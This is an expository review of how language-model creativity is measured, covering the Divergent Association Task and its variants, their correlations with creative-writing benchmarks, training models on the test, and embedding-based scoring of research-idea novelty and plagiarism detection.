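Honghua Chen and Nai Ding gave the DAT to five language models in *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models*. When GPT-4 always chose its most probable next word, it scored 89.1, higher than 96% of the 8,572 people in Olson's online sample. Its predecessor GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8, slightly above the human average, and three smaller models scored lower.

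Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used a much larger human sample of 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex. They collected 500 lists from each model, each in a new conversation. GPT-4 beat the human average, Google's Gemini Pro was statistically level with it, and the other models fell below. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, did worse than the original GPT-4. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2026 with a different set of models, and in that version Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B also beat the human average. According to The Brighter Side of News, in *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*, the more creative half of the participants still outscored every model. That comparison favors people because the researchers selected the top half of participants by score but didn't do the same with the models' lists.

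The team also checked that the models were following the instructions by asking them simply to list ten words. Every model scored lower on this prompt than on the DAT. The models therefore do respond to a request for unrelated words, but this result doesn't show how they find them.

Language models may mostly repeat a list that works. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%, while "ocean" appeared in over 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. Repeating words across lists doesn't lower a DAT score, because the program compares words only within a list. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, used only 13 different words across 40 lists and put "basket" in every one. It averaged 84.0, well above the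 human mean.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues argue that repetition doesn't explain GPT-4's success. When they raised its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, the lists became more varied and the average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on one memorised list, but it also means that added randomness raised the score, which is a less flattering explanation for the improvement. Nakajima and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised scores in some model families and lowered them in others.

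### Why random nouns do so well

Nouns chosen completely at random score even higher. Chen and Ding drew random nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and these lists outscored most people and most of the models. In the study by Nakajima and colleagues, 500 lists of random nouns from the same database outscored every model family. That result covered fifteen models released between 2022 and 2025 and held at every temperature. The study measured distance with Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, instead of GloVe.

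Random nouns do well because of the geometry of vectors with many dimensions. The cosine between two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in n dimensions is a sum of n products. Each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.058, so nearly every pair of random directions is close to a right angle. Seven random directions form 21 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the standard deviation to 0.058/√21, or about 0.013. Seven random directions would therefore score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3.

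Real word vectors aren't spread that evenly, so random nouns usually score below 100. But most nouns in a dictionary are still unrelated to each other. If "anvil" is closely related to 200 nouns out of 40,000, a random draw will pick one of them about once in 200 tries. A random-number generator can therefore pick unrelated words without having to resist associations, as a person must.

The random baseline draws on WordNet, which is full of technical terms that the rules forbid. Nakajima and colleagues applied the same filter to the random lists and the models' lists, but it checks only whether a word is an English common noun. A random draw from everyday words would be a fairer baseline, especially under GloVe, which can inflate the novelty of uncommon nouns.

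### Rare words and knowing the score

Chen and Ding tested how rare words affect GloVe scores. They measured rarity by surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of a word's frequency. A word that appears once per thousand words of text has a surprisal of 6.9, and one that appears once per million has 13.8. Lists with higher average surprisal got higher DAT scores, both among people's lists and among randomly drawn ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo still beat the average person when compared at equal surprisal, but GPT-4's lead shrank, so part of that lead came from using rarer words.

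This was one reason Nakajima and colleagues switched to Sentence-BERT, which builds a word's vector from fragments and so has some information to use even when the whole word is rare. Scores rose less steeply with surprisal under Sentence-BERT than under GloVe at all three temperatures they tested, although the two methods ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73). Random nouns still scored highest under Sentence-BERT, so the rare-word bonus in GloVe can't fully explain their high scores.

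Telling a model how to choose words can also raise its score. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to use a strategy based on varying etymology, and GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model both scored higher. Using words from different roots doesn't obviously make a list more creative.

Nakajima and colleagues took a more direct approach, asking each model for ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score" without explaining how the score works. Most model families did better than under the normal instructions, and the difference was usually statistically significant. Naming the test was evidently enough to help, perhaps because the models' training data included descriptions of it. This was so even though models, like people, may have no direct access to the scoring algorithm, as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had argued.

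The result is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. The new prompt also left out the ban on technical vocabulary, so some of the gain may come from looser rules. No one rated the lists. Asking for the highest score on a test of unrelated words is also close to asking for unrelated words. Still, the experiment shows that scores depend on familiarity with the test as well as on ability.

Researchers who test people try to prevent this. The Divergent Association Task website recommends taking the test before learning more about it, and *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* describes a study in which participants were told not to consult a dictionary or any other source. Either precaution does little for a language model already trained on text about the test.

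### A program that picks distant words

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program that works directly on word vectors:

1. Take about 42,000 English nouns that appear in both WordNet and GloVe.
2. Choose the first word at random.
3. For every noun not yet on the list, calculate its average cosine similarity to the words already chosen, and add the noun with the lowest average.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is complete.

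Computer scientists call such a program greedy because it makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead. With the three vectors from the first section, a program that starts with "coffee" computes a cosine of 0.89 for "tea" and 0 for "treaty", so it adds "treaty".

When every vector has length 1, a noun's average cosine to the chosen words equals the dot product of its vector with their mean vector. In step 3, the program therefore picks the noun whose vector points most nearly away from the mean of the list so far. This keeps the mean vector short, which a high score requires. A list of ten takes nine rounds of about 42,000 dot products, which a laptop can easily compute.

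Over 120 runs, the program's lists averaged 94.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the random first word hardly mattered. The average was 81.1 for 2,082 lists from 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The program and model figures are averages over three sets of embeddings (GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT), but the human figure uses GloVe alone because Schapiro and colleagues had people's final scores but not their words. The gap between the program and people is therefore approximate. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged 91.7 under GloVe.

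The program shows that a very high score requires no creativity, but language models may get their scores in a different way. A model could have memorised a list of distant words, learned something like the greedy procedure during training, or become good at connecting remote ideas in general. Schapiro and colleagues point out that only the general ability should be expected to help with other creative work, and the DAT score can't distinguish it from the other two.

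### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the test by bringing back appropriateness. In their Conditional DAT, released in January 2026, the model gets a cue word and must name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible yet all associated with the cue. Given "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship, inclusion". The first seven valid words count, as before, and they now get two scores:

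novelty = the average of 100 · (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over the 21 pairs of words

appropriateness = the average of 100 · (1 + cos(c, wᵢ)) over the seven words, where c is the cue

Novelty is the original DAT score. Appropriateness is 100 for words whose embeddings are at right angles to the cue's, and it rises as they get closer to it. Random nouns should score low on appropriateness, and near-synonyms of the cue should score low on novelty.

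Appropriateness serves as a quality gate, a rule that gives a model credit for novelty only if it passes a separate test of quality or relevance. The researchers ran each model on 539 cues and compared its appropriateness scores with those of 500 lists of random nouns. A model passes if its average is higher and a t-test, which judges whether a difference between two averages could be due to chance, gives a p-value below 0.001 after a correction for testing many models. Models that pass are ranked by average novelty alone.

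All fifteen models passed at every temperature. Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o-mini generally got the highest scores, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue and used less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that the training that makes large models helpful and safe also makes them more conventional.

### How much the gate keeps out

Every model passed the gate, so the gate had no effect on the ranking. Adding the cue to the prompt and measuring only novelty would have produced the same ranking. The cue still mattered because it led the models to write relevant words.

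The gate is also very easy to pass. With about 540 lists on one side and 500 on the other, a t-test gives a p-value below 0.001 once the averages differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. The smallest difference between any model and random nouns was about ten times that, at 2.07 standard deviations, for GPT-3.5-Turbo at high temperature. If a model like this replaced six of its seven scored words with random nouns, its lead would fall to about a seventh, or 0.3 standard deviations, and it would still pass. Its novelty would rise nearly to that of random lists, which were the most novel of all, so by this rough calculation one relevant word in seven is enough to win.

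The t-test is also applied to a model's average over all the cues, not to each list, so a nonsensical list for one cue keeps its full novelty score as long as enough of the other lists are relevant. Adding more cues makes the gate even easier to pass, because smaller differences are significant in a larger sample.

Ranking by novelty alone rewards models for choosing words less related to the cue. Suppose every word has cosine c with the cue and the words have nothing else in common. Any two of them then have cosine c². Lowering c from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces appropriateness from 140 to 120 and raises novelty from 84 to 96, so some of the trade-off between the two scores is arithmetic. The small models with the highest novelty also had the lowest appropriateness, so they may have scored high only because they followed the task less closely. When Nakajima and colleagues instead measured how much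 each model outperformed a simple trade-off between random words and obvious associations, results were mixed and the larger models did slightly better.

A rerun by Schapiro and colleagues, with 50 cues and more recent models, gives further reason to doubt that small models are more creative. GPT-4o-mini again beat the larger GPT-4o on novelty, by 71.5 to 66.3. But in the GPT-5 family the larger models scored higher, with 69.8 for GPT-5, 68.0 for GPT-5-mini and 63.1 for GPT-5-nano. The smallest Llama model they tested, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest score of all.

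Their rerun also shows that the gate can catch incoherent output, though it would probably not catch output chosen to raise the score. They raised the temperature as high as 2.0, where some models begin to produce nonsense, and several models failed the gate at one or more settings. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed at every setting. For nine other models, leaving out the failed settings lowered the novelty score, by as much as four points for Llama 3.3 70B.

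Such a model could exploit the gate because it is also an embedding similarity, which Sentence-BERT calculates from the same vectors as novelty. Before picking distant words, the greedy program would only need to discard every noun whose cosine similarity with the cue is below some threshold. It would then pass the gate and get a high novelty score without understanding the cue any better than before.

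Novelty rankings on the Conditional DAT also depend on the encoder. The rankings under GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, but the ranking under plain BERT, whose vectors lie close together, had no significant correlation with the others. The study's human data are little help in choosing between encoders, because they consist of only 99 word lists from 11 people, mostly native speakers of Dutch, and nobody rated how creative the models' lists were.

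Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that the right minimum level of appropriateness is an open question. They suggest sending doubtful lists to human reviewers or a language model, either of which could judge relevance without using the vectors that determine the novelty score.

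## What word-distance tests predict about language models

A short program can score far above the human average on the DAT, but when nobody is gaming the test, its scores may still predict how well ordinary language models do creative work. Schapiro and colleagues checked this by comparing models' scores on several word tests with their results on benchmarks of creative work.

### Tests and benchmarks

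Each of 55 models from ten developers took the DAT 40 times at each of three temperatures. The lists were scored with GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT, and the main results use the average of the three scores after they were put on a common scale. The models also took the Conditional DAT, in which the words must relate to a cue, and PACE, in which they produce chains of associations. In a fourth test, the Remote Associates Test, they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". This test has right answers, so scoring it doesn't require embeddings.

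The team then gathered existing scores on seven benchmarks, which cover four kinds of creative achievement:

- Creative writing: in Chatbot Arena, people vote between two models' answers to a creative-writing prompt. EQ-Bench has the language model Claude Sonnet compare answers to 32 prompts. Mazur has several language models grade short stories that must include certain elements.
- Output diversity: Hivemind measures how far apart a model's repeated answers to the same open question lie in an embedding space. NoveltyBench gives credit for good answers that aren't equivalent to earlier ones.
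- Combinatorial creativity: Kombine asks for surprising and useful connections between unrelated things.
- Scientific ideation: LiveIdeaBench asks for a research idea based on a single keyword, and language models judge it.

### Validity and specificity

Newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, so two tests can correlate just because both reflect general ability. The study therefore reports two numbers for each pair of test and benchmark. Validity is the ordinary correlation between test and benchmark scores. Specificity is the correlation after adjusting the benchmark scores for general ability. The researchers use accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects, as a proxy for general ability. They fit a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from MMLU-Pro accuracy, subtract the prediction, and correlate the test scores with the remainder.

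Suppose a test has validity v and correlates with general ability at a, while the benchmark correlates with general ability at R. Then

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²).

These three correlations constrain each other. If the test tracks the benchmark closely and the benchmark tracks general ability closely, the test must track general ability too. For given positive v and R, the smallest possible a is vR − √((1 − v²)(1 − R²)). Putting this into the formula gives the bound that Schapiro and colleagues prove:

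specificity ≤ v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²).

Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ratings correlate with MMLU-Pro, a measure of general ability, at R = 0.87. A test that predicted those ratings perfectly (v = 1) would have the same correlation with MMLU-Pro, so its specificity could be at most √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49.

The bound is much looser for weaker tests. The DAT's validity on this benchmark is 0.49, which gives a ceiling of 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1.00, or no limit. In the abstract of a conference version, Schapiro and colleagues report that existing tests are far below the theoretical limits and infer that there is meaningful room for better ones. There may be, but the bound shows only that a better test is mathematically possible, not that a list of ten nouns carries enough information for one.

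### The DAT and creative writing

Each cell in this table gives validity first and specificity second. The number of models is for validity. Specificity is often based on fewer models because some have no MMLU-Pro score.

| Benchmark | Models | DAT | PACE | Remote Associates Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena writing | 54 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.08 |
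| Mazur writing | 21 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Hivemind | 25 | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 27 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Kombine | 20 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

Surprisingly, the DAT was the only test whose validity and specificity were statistically significant on all three creative writing benchmarks. The Remote Associates Test also correlated with writing, but controlling for general ability removed most of that correlation, so the test seems to measure mostly general ability. The Conditional DAT, which should be the better test in theory, did not correlate significantly with any of the writing benchmarks.

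On Mazur, controlling for general ability raised the DAT's correlation from 0.61 to 0.68. Mazur scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at 0.47. If the DAT were unrelated to general ability among these models (a = 0), the control would remove only variation in Mazur scores that the DAT could not predict, and the formula would give a specificity of 0.61/√(1 − 0.47²) = 0.69.

The correlation of 0.61 warrants caution. With 21 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.82. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, such as GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. The Mazur scores also come from an old version of the leaderboard, which the team kept because it covered the most models. The benchmark's judges and scoring method have since changed.

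The two highest specificities also come from the two writing benchmarks judged by language models. If those judges favour unusual vocabulary, which can also raise DAT scores, part of the correlation may not reflect better writing. The specificity was lower on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. A single exam is also a limited measure of general ability, and may miss skills such as following detailed instructions, which would help a model both list nouns and write a story.

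The favourable result also depends on averaging the three embedding models. Under GloVe alone, the standard way to score the DAT, specificity was 0.29, 0.31 and 0.55 on the three writing benchmarks, and only the 0.55 was significant. Averaging probably helps because errors specific to one set of vectors partly cancel. Researchers who use the DAT to compare language models should therefore score it with more than one embedding model.

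### One varied answer or many

None of the tests, including the DAT, significantly predicted output diversity. The DAT ignores repetition across lists. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, wrote "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at the lowest temperature and in all 40 at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in every list at every temperature.

Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity, the ability to connect remote concepts in a single answer, from distributional creativity, the ability to give different answers when asked again. They call the combination of high point creativity and low distributional creativity "jagged". A model can also be high in both. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th on the DAT and used 351 different words out of a possible 400 across 40 lists, while GPT-5.4 used 98.

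Training may be part of the reason models repeat themselves. The team compared five base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. With the further training, the average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Mistral 7B's score rose from 77.2 to 81.2 even though it went from 351 different words to 15 and included "apple" in every list. The evidence for the loss of variety is stronger than for the rise in scores, because variety fell in all five models, whereas Gemma 2 9B accounts for more than half of the average rise in score and Qwen2.5 7B's score fell.

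This kind of repetition matters less for a person taking the DAT. Someone who always thinks of "quasar" first is still unusual if nobody else does. A chatbot gives its usual answer to everyone who asks, so an idea that looks original in one conversation can be commonplace across thousands.

The correlations are weak evidence that the DAT is unrelated to output diversity. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.62. The Hivemind scores are also rough, because the team had to estimate each model's average from published percentages in ten similarity bands. This could put a score off by as much as 0.05, and the scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.23. The word counts are stronger evidence, because they show directly that a model can get a top DAT score while repeating itself.

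### Chains of associations

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) introduces the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE). A model gets a seed word and names three associations, each of which starts a separate 20-word chain. Each new word should be associated only with the word before it. A chain might run "rock, stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time, clock", moving far from the first word through ordinary steps.

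The score is the same as for forward flow. If D(i, j) is the cosine distance between words i and j, a chain of n words scores

(1/(n − 1)) · Σ [average of D(i, j) over all j < i], summed over i = 2 to n.

Suppose a chain has three words, with a distance of 0.4 between neighbours and 0.8 between the first and last words. The second word scores 0.4, the third scores (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and the chain scores 0.5. A model's score is the average over three chains for each of 110 seeds. As with forward flow, a chain of random words would score high.

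PACE's rankings of 30 models correlated at 0.74 with Chatbot Arena's creative-writing rankings and 0.66 with its overall rankings. For the 23 models with MMLU-Pro results, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.51. Qiu and Hu conclude that PACE captures creativity better than it captures general performance. But the gap between 0.74 and 0.66 is small for 30 models, and the table above shows how much of the correlation general ability explains. PACE had the highest validity on two of the three writing benchmarks, but its specificity was much lower and not significant on EQ-Bench.

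Qiu and Hu give a narrow 95% interval for the 0.74, from 0.68 to 0.77, but they got it by resampling seed words, not models. The interval shows that the result doesn't depend on a few seeds, but it is weak evidence of how well PACE would rank a different set of models. Their result also depended on the embeddings, falling to 0.53 with a version of GloVe trained on 6 billion words. Schapiro and colleagues found no such drop with a version trained on 840 billion, so the smaller version may have caused it.

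### Novelty scores that disagree

If novelty were a single ability, different measures of it should rank models similarly. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and coding. It sorted 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. The DAT counts as a diversity measure because it compares a model's words only with each other.

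Across tasks, quality measures mostly correlated with each other, as did diversity measures. Novelty measures often correlated weakly or negatively with each other and with the quality and diversity measures. For example, a score for shifts in meaning between neighbouring sentences of a story had a correlation of −0.25 with a score for unusual techniques in computer code. With only 17 models, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it gives no evidence that the two scores measure the same thing.

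Hou and colleagues attribute the disagreement between measures to the tasks' different reference sets, such as ordinary uses for an object, known solutions to a problem or existing human writing. They see it as a reason to report all the measures. This makes sense if each measure is sound, but the coding score has a flaw. It measures the share of techniques in a model's program that don't appear in human solutions, whether or not the program works. Broken code can therefore score as novel, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense would get a perfect score. Their mathematics task avoids this by counting a solution as novel only if it is correct.

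### Training models on the DAT

Correlations across existing models can't show what happens when developers start to optimise a score. Fukuda, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Japanese Creativity Benchmarks and Applying them to Enhance LLM Creativity*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a Japanese version of the DAT. They tried three methods separately:

1. Imitation: the model learned to copy the best 16,384 of 131,072 lists of random nouns.
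2. Preference training: the model wrote 131,072 lists itself and learned to make lists like its best 16,384 more probable and lists like its worst 16,384 less probable. The team then repeated the process with new lists.
3. Reinforcement learning: the model received ten times its DAT score as a reward, or nothing if a list was invalid or repeated an earlier one.

Two rounds of preference training raised the DAT score most. To see whether creativity had improved more generally, the team used 700 questions in the style of Paul Torrance's creativity tests and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5.

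| Model | Mean DAT distance, before → after | Different words used, before → after | General creativity grade, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow-8B | 0.524 → 0.594 | 8,026 → 5,689 | 3.69 → 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.519 → 0.554 | 7,839 → 4,464 | 3.46 → 3.47 |
| llm-jp-3-7.2b | 0.521 → 0.567 | 20,999 → 16,420 | 3.42 → 3.48 |

Two of the models overtook random nouns, which scored 0.555, and Qwen nearly did. All three used fewer different words even though they produced more valid lists than before. Fukuda and colleagues think the models learned to favour particular groups of words that score well. The general grades hardly changed. The models also did no better at rewriting fairy tales in a modern style, which the team scored by embedding distance from the original.

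The small gain for llm-jp probably came from better instruction-following and listing of items, as Fukuda and colleagues suggest, rather than from greater creativity. Only about a fifth of its DAT lists were valid before training, compared with 98% afterwards. The same skills would also help on questions that ask for many ideas. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on this model. Only 11% of its lists were valid, although those averaged 0.558, and its general grade fell to 3.31.

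This comes close to gaming. However, the study could have missed a small improvement, because the training was brief and GPT-4o's grades, which stood in for human ones, correlated with them at only 0.65 on 105 answers.

An experiment with human raters found that the same rise in DAT scores can mean different things. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) altered six open models in two ways. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, calculated from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring DAT answers, to a model's internal activity. The other method, also called CreativityNeuro, enlarges weights that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and uses DAT scores only to choose its settings. Both methods brought the models to about the 94th percentile of human DAT scores.

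The team then asked 720 people to rate the models' uses for objects and their ideas for game-show challenges. CreativityNeuro raised average originality by 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges. Activation steering brought no reliable improvement on either task, although its DAT scores were just as good as CreativityNeuro's. CreativityNeuro also made the suggested uses less useful. One of its top-rated answers was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood, which raters found original and surprising but not very practical.

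Training on a word game in which distant answers must also be useful has had somewhat better results. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick certain words on a board and avoid the others. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". Another language model guessed from the clue, and the reward was the share of target words it found, minus the share of wrong words it picked and the share of its guesses that weren't on the board. An unrelated clue therefore gets little reward, however distant it is. An 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on eight of ten creativity benchmarks, but models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters became better at reasoning and less creative.

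## Judging whether research ideas are new

To judge whether a research idea is new, a program needs a record of earlier work, which it doesn't need to score a list of ten nouns. Novelty scores for research ideas matter more now that language models produce such ideas by the thousand. A pipeline that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2024 generates about 4,000 short ideas on a topic and uses text embeddings to discard about 95% of them as duplicates of one another. Comparing the remaining ideas with the literature is harder.

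The usual method is to embed the idea and a collection of earlier papers, then measure the distance to the nearest one or the nearest few. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) bases its tests on the premise that novelty is always relative to a reference set. The choice of set can decide the score. An economics paper will look very new in a collection of biology papers, and a method from 2017 will look more original beside papers from 2016 than beside today's. Researchers can also compare a system's output with its earlier attempts, which shows whether the system is still exploring but not whether people have already tried the same thing.

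### Four distances compared with human labels

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, August 2026) used both kinds of reference set. The study ran AI agents on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent had eight hours to make up to ten attempts. Each attempt started with a new plan and ended with code that ran and earned a valid score.

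Three annotators with machine-learning experience rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 on how much each differed from earlier attempts in the same run. A 0 meant repeating an earlier approach with little change, such as a new learning rate. A 1 meant recombining familiar parts, a 2 meant adding something new, a 3 meant doing both, and a 4 meant rethinking the problem itself. The annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

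The team then tried four embedding measures. Nearest neighbour is the distance from the new attempt to the closest earlier one, and mean is its average distance to the earlier attempts, both as defined in the first section. Centroid is the cosine distance from the new attempt to the average of the earlier attempts' vectors. Graph edit cost is the cost of adding the new attempt to a network as a point linked to every earlier attempt whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.4.

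Suppose an agent has tried a decision-tree model and a neural network, whose vectors are at right angles, and now combines the two. The combined solution's vector lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so the nearest-neighbour and mean distances are both 0.29. The centroid distance is 0, because the new vector points in the same direction as the mean. If the new point and each link count as one edit, the graph edit distance is 3, the highest possible with two earlier attempts, while an attempt unrelated to either would score 1.

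| Measure | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge, using the annotators' scale | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.64 |
| Centroid | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.50 |
| Graph edit cost | −0.33 |

The graph measure came out negative because its value rises with the number of similar earlier attempts. Even with its sign reversed, it would be well behind the other three. Bhushan and colleagues point out that an attempt with many links may be a creative combination, so neither a high nor a low number of links is a good measure of novelty. If most solutions to a task have a similarity above 0.4, the value also mostly reflects the number of earlier attempts.

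Nearest-neighbour distance probably did best because it matches the annotators' question. An attempt that repeats any earlier one is routine, however different from the rest. But part of the correlation may come from timing, because more earlier attempts can lower the nearest-neighbour distance but never raise it, and the agents' attempts became less original as a run went on.

To compare the agents' solutions with people's, Bhushan and colleagues collected between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks (documents containing a competitor's code) for each competition. They used embedding distance to find the notebooks closest to an agent's solution, and GPT-5 rated how far the solution departed from them, from 0 to 4. They added the rating because they could mistake surface differences for new algorithms if they relied on distance alone. They also had a language model summarise all the code before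 embedding it, to reduce the influence of coding style.

An agent using GPT-5 averaged 1.42 on this scale, compared with 0.74 for human notebooks that earned a gold medal after the competition closed. The human authors could study everyone else's solutions first, which may have kept them closer to the reference set. Among the medal-winning notebooks, novelty rose with success, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.74 for gold, but only 21% of the GPT-5 agent's runs reached medal level.

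Solutions written for a different competition had the highest average novelty score, 2.39, even though a language model made the final judgement. Bhushan and colleagues treat this score as a ceiling for irrelevant difference and take the agents' lower scores as evidence that their novelty had some direction. The study avoids rewarding code for the wrong problem only because it measures performance separately.

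### Old methods in new words

An AI-written proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) matched the proposal step by step to a method that Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published in 2023, and all three agreed that it copied their method. The proposal builds a "resonance graph", which the 2023 paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. "Resonance" is a term from physics and acoustics, so the new name probably moves the proposal's embedding away from the original without changing the method.

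Si and colleagues had presented this proposal as an example of their pipeline's output. Their expert reviewers hadn't noticed its source, and had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that the reviewers missed copying because no one had asked them to look for it. They recruited 13 experts, told them to assume plagiarism, and gave them 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals from the same pipeline, four of Si and colleagues' published examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes them up. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

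The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Some of the others remained unconfirmed because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more, but the 24% already reflects those corrections. The study has no figure for human-written proposals examined with the same suspicion, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do.

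The pipeline already included a plagiarism check, which searched the academic database Semantic Scholar and had a language model compare each proposal with the ten most relevant papers. It discarded only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested several detectors on them:

| What the detector had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
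|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. On a subset of 36 copies, neither OpenScholar, which searches 237 million embedded passages and also uses keywords, nor Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught any. The detection rates don't account for false alarms. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so a detector that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%.

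Embeddings detect copies much better when the source is in a small collection. Liu and Zhai took papers from ten research tasks, added a copy or paraphrase of each to a pool of at most one or two thousand earlier papers, and checked whether the original paper's novelty score fell. Nearest-paper distance fell for every exact copy and 99% of paraphrases. This test is easier than it sounds, because the paraphrase only has to be closer to the original than everything else in the pool is. The distance between them may still be large enough for a disguised copy to score as more novel than an original idea in a crowded field.

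Copying from several sources is harder to detect. When Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and planted each in a different paper, nearest-paper distance fell in only 66% of cases. They also collected 197 real cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a submission's novelty by citing an earlier paper. Adding the cited paper to the pool lowered the distance only 25% of the time, because some other paper was usually nearer. The cited papers had a median rank of eighth among their submissions' neighbours. Reviewers evidently object to particular overlaps, and papers with those overlaps don't always rank highest on overall similarity.

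### Small changes that matter

The opposite error is to give a low score to an important idea because most of its text is familiar. In the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed a new geometry by keeping most of Euclid's assumptions but allowing more than one parallel to a given line to pass through a point. A summary of their assumptions could share nearly every sentence with a summary of Euclid's, so the two embeddings would probably be very close. In Adeola's experiment with short texts, described earlier, changing one fact moved the embedding about a twentieth as far as a wordy restatement did.

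One cause is that a single vector has to represent a whole paper. Suppose an encoder weights a paper's problem, method and findings equally, so that the overall cosine is the average of their three cosines. A paper with a familiar problem and findings but a completely new method, at a right angle to earlier ones, gets a distance of (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. A paper that differs by 0.4 on all three gets 0.40 and counts as more novel, although no part of it is very new.

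Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, trained separate encoders for research problems, methods and findings. They drew training pairs from 259,340 AI papers linked by citations and used a language model to label which of these aspects each pair shared. To score a new idea, the program splits it into steps and compares each step with earlier work on the same aspect. These separate comparisons show which step is new, which a single distance can't do.

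However, the overall score correlated only moderately (0.37) with experts' novelty ratings of 93 ideas, though this was higher than for any open language model the team tried as a judge. With so few ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.53. The score is still a weighted average, so one new step among many familiar ones raises it only a little.

### Correcting for crowded fields

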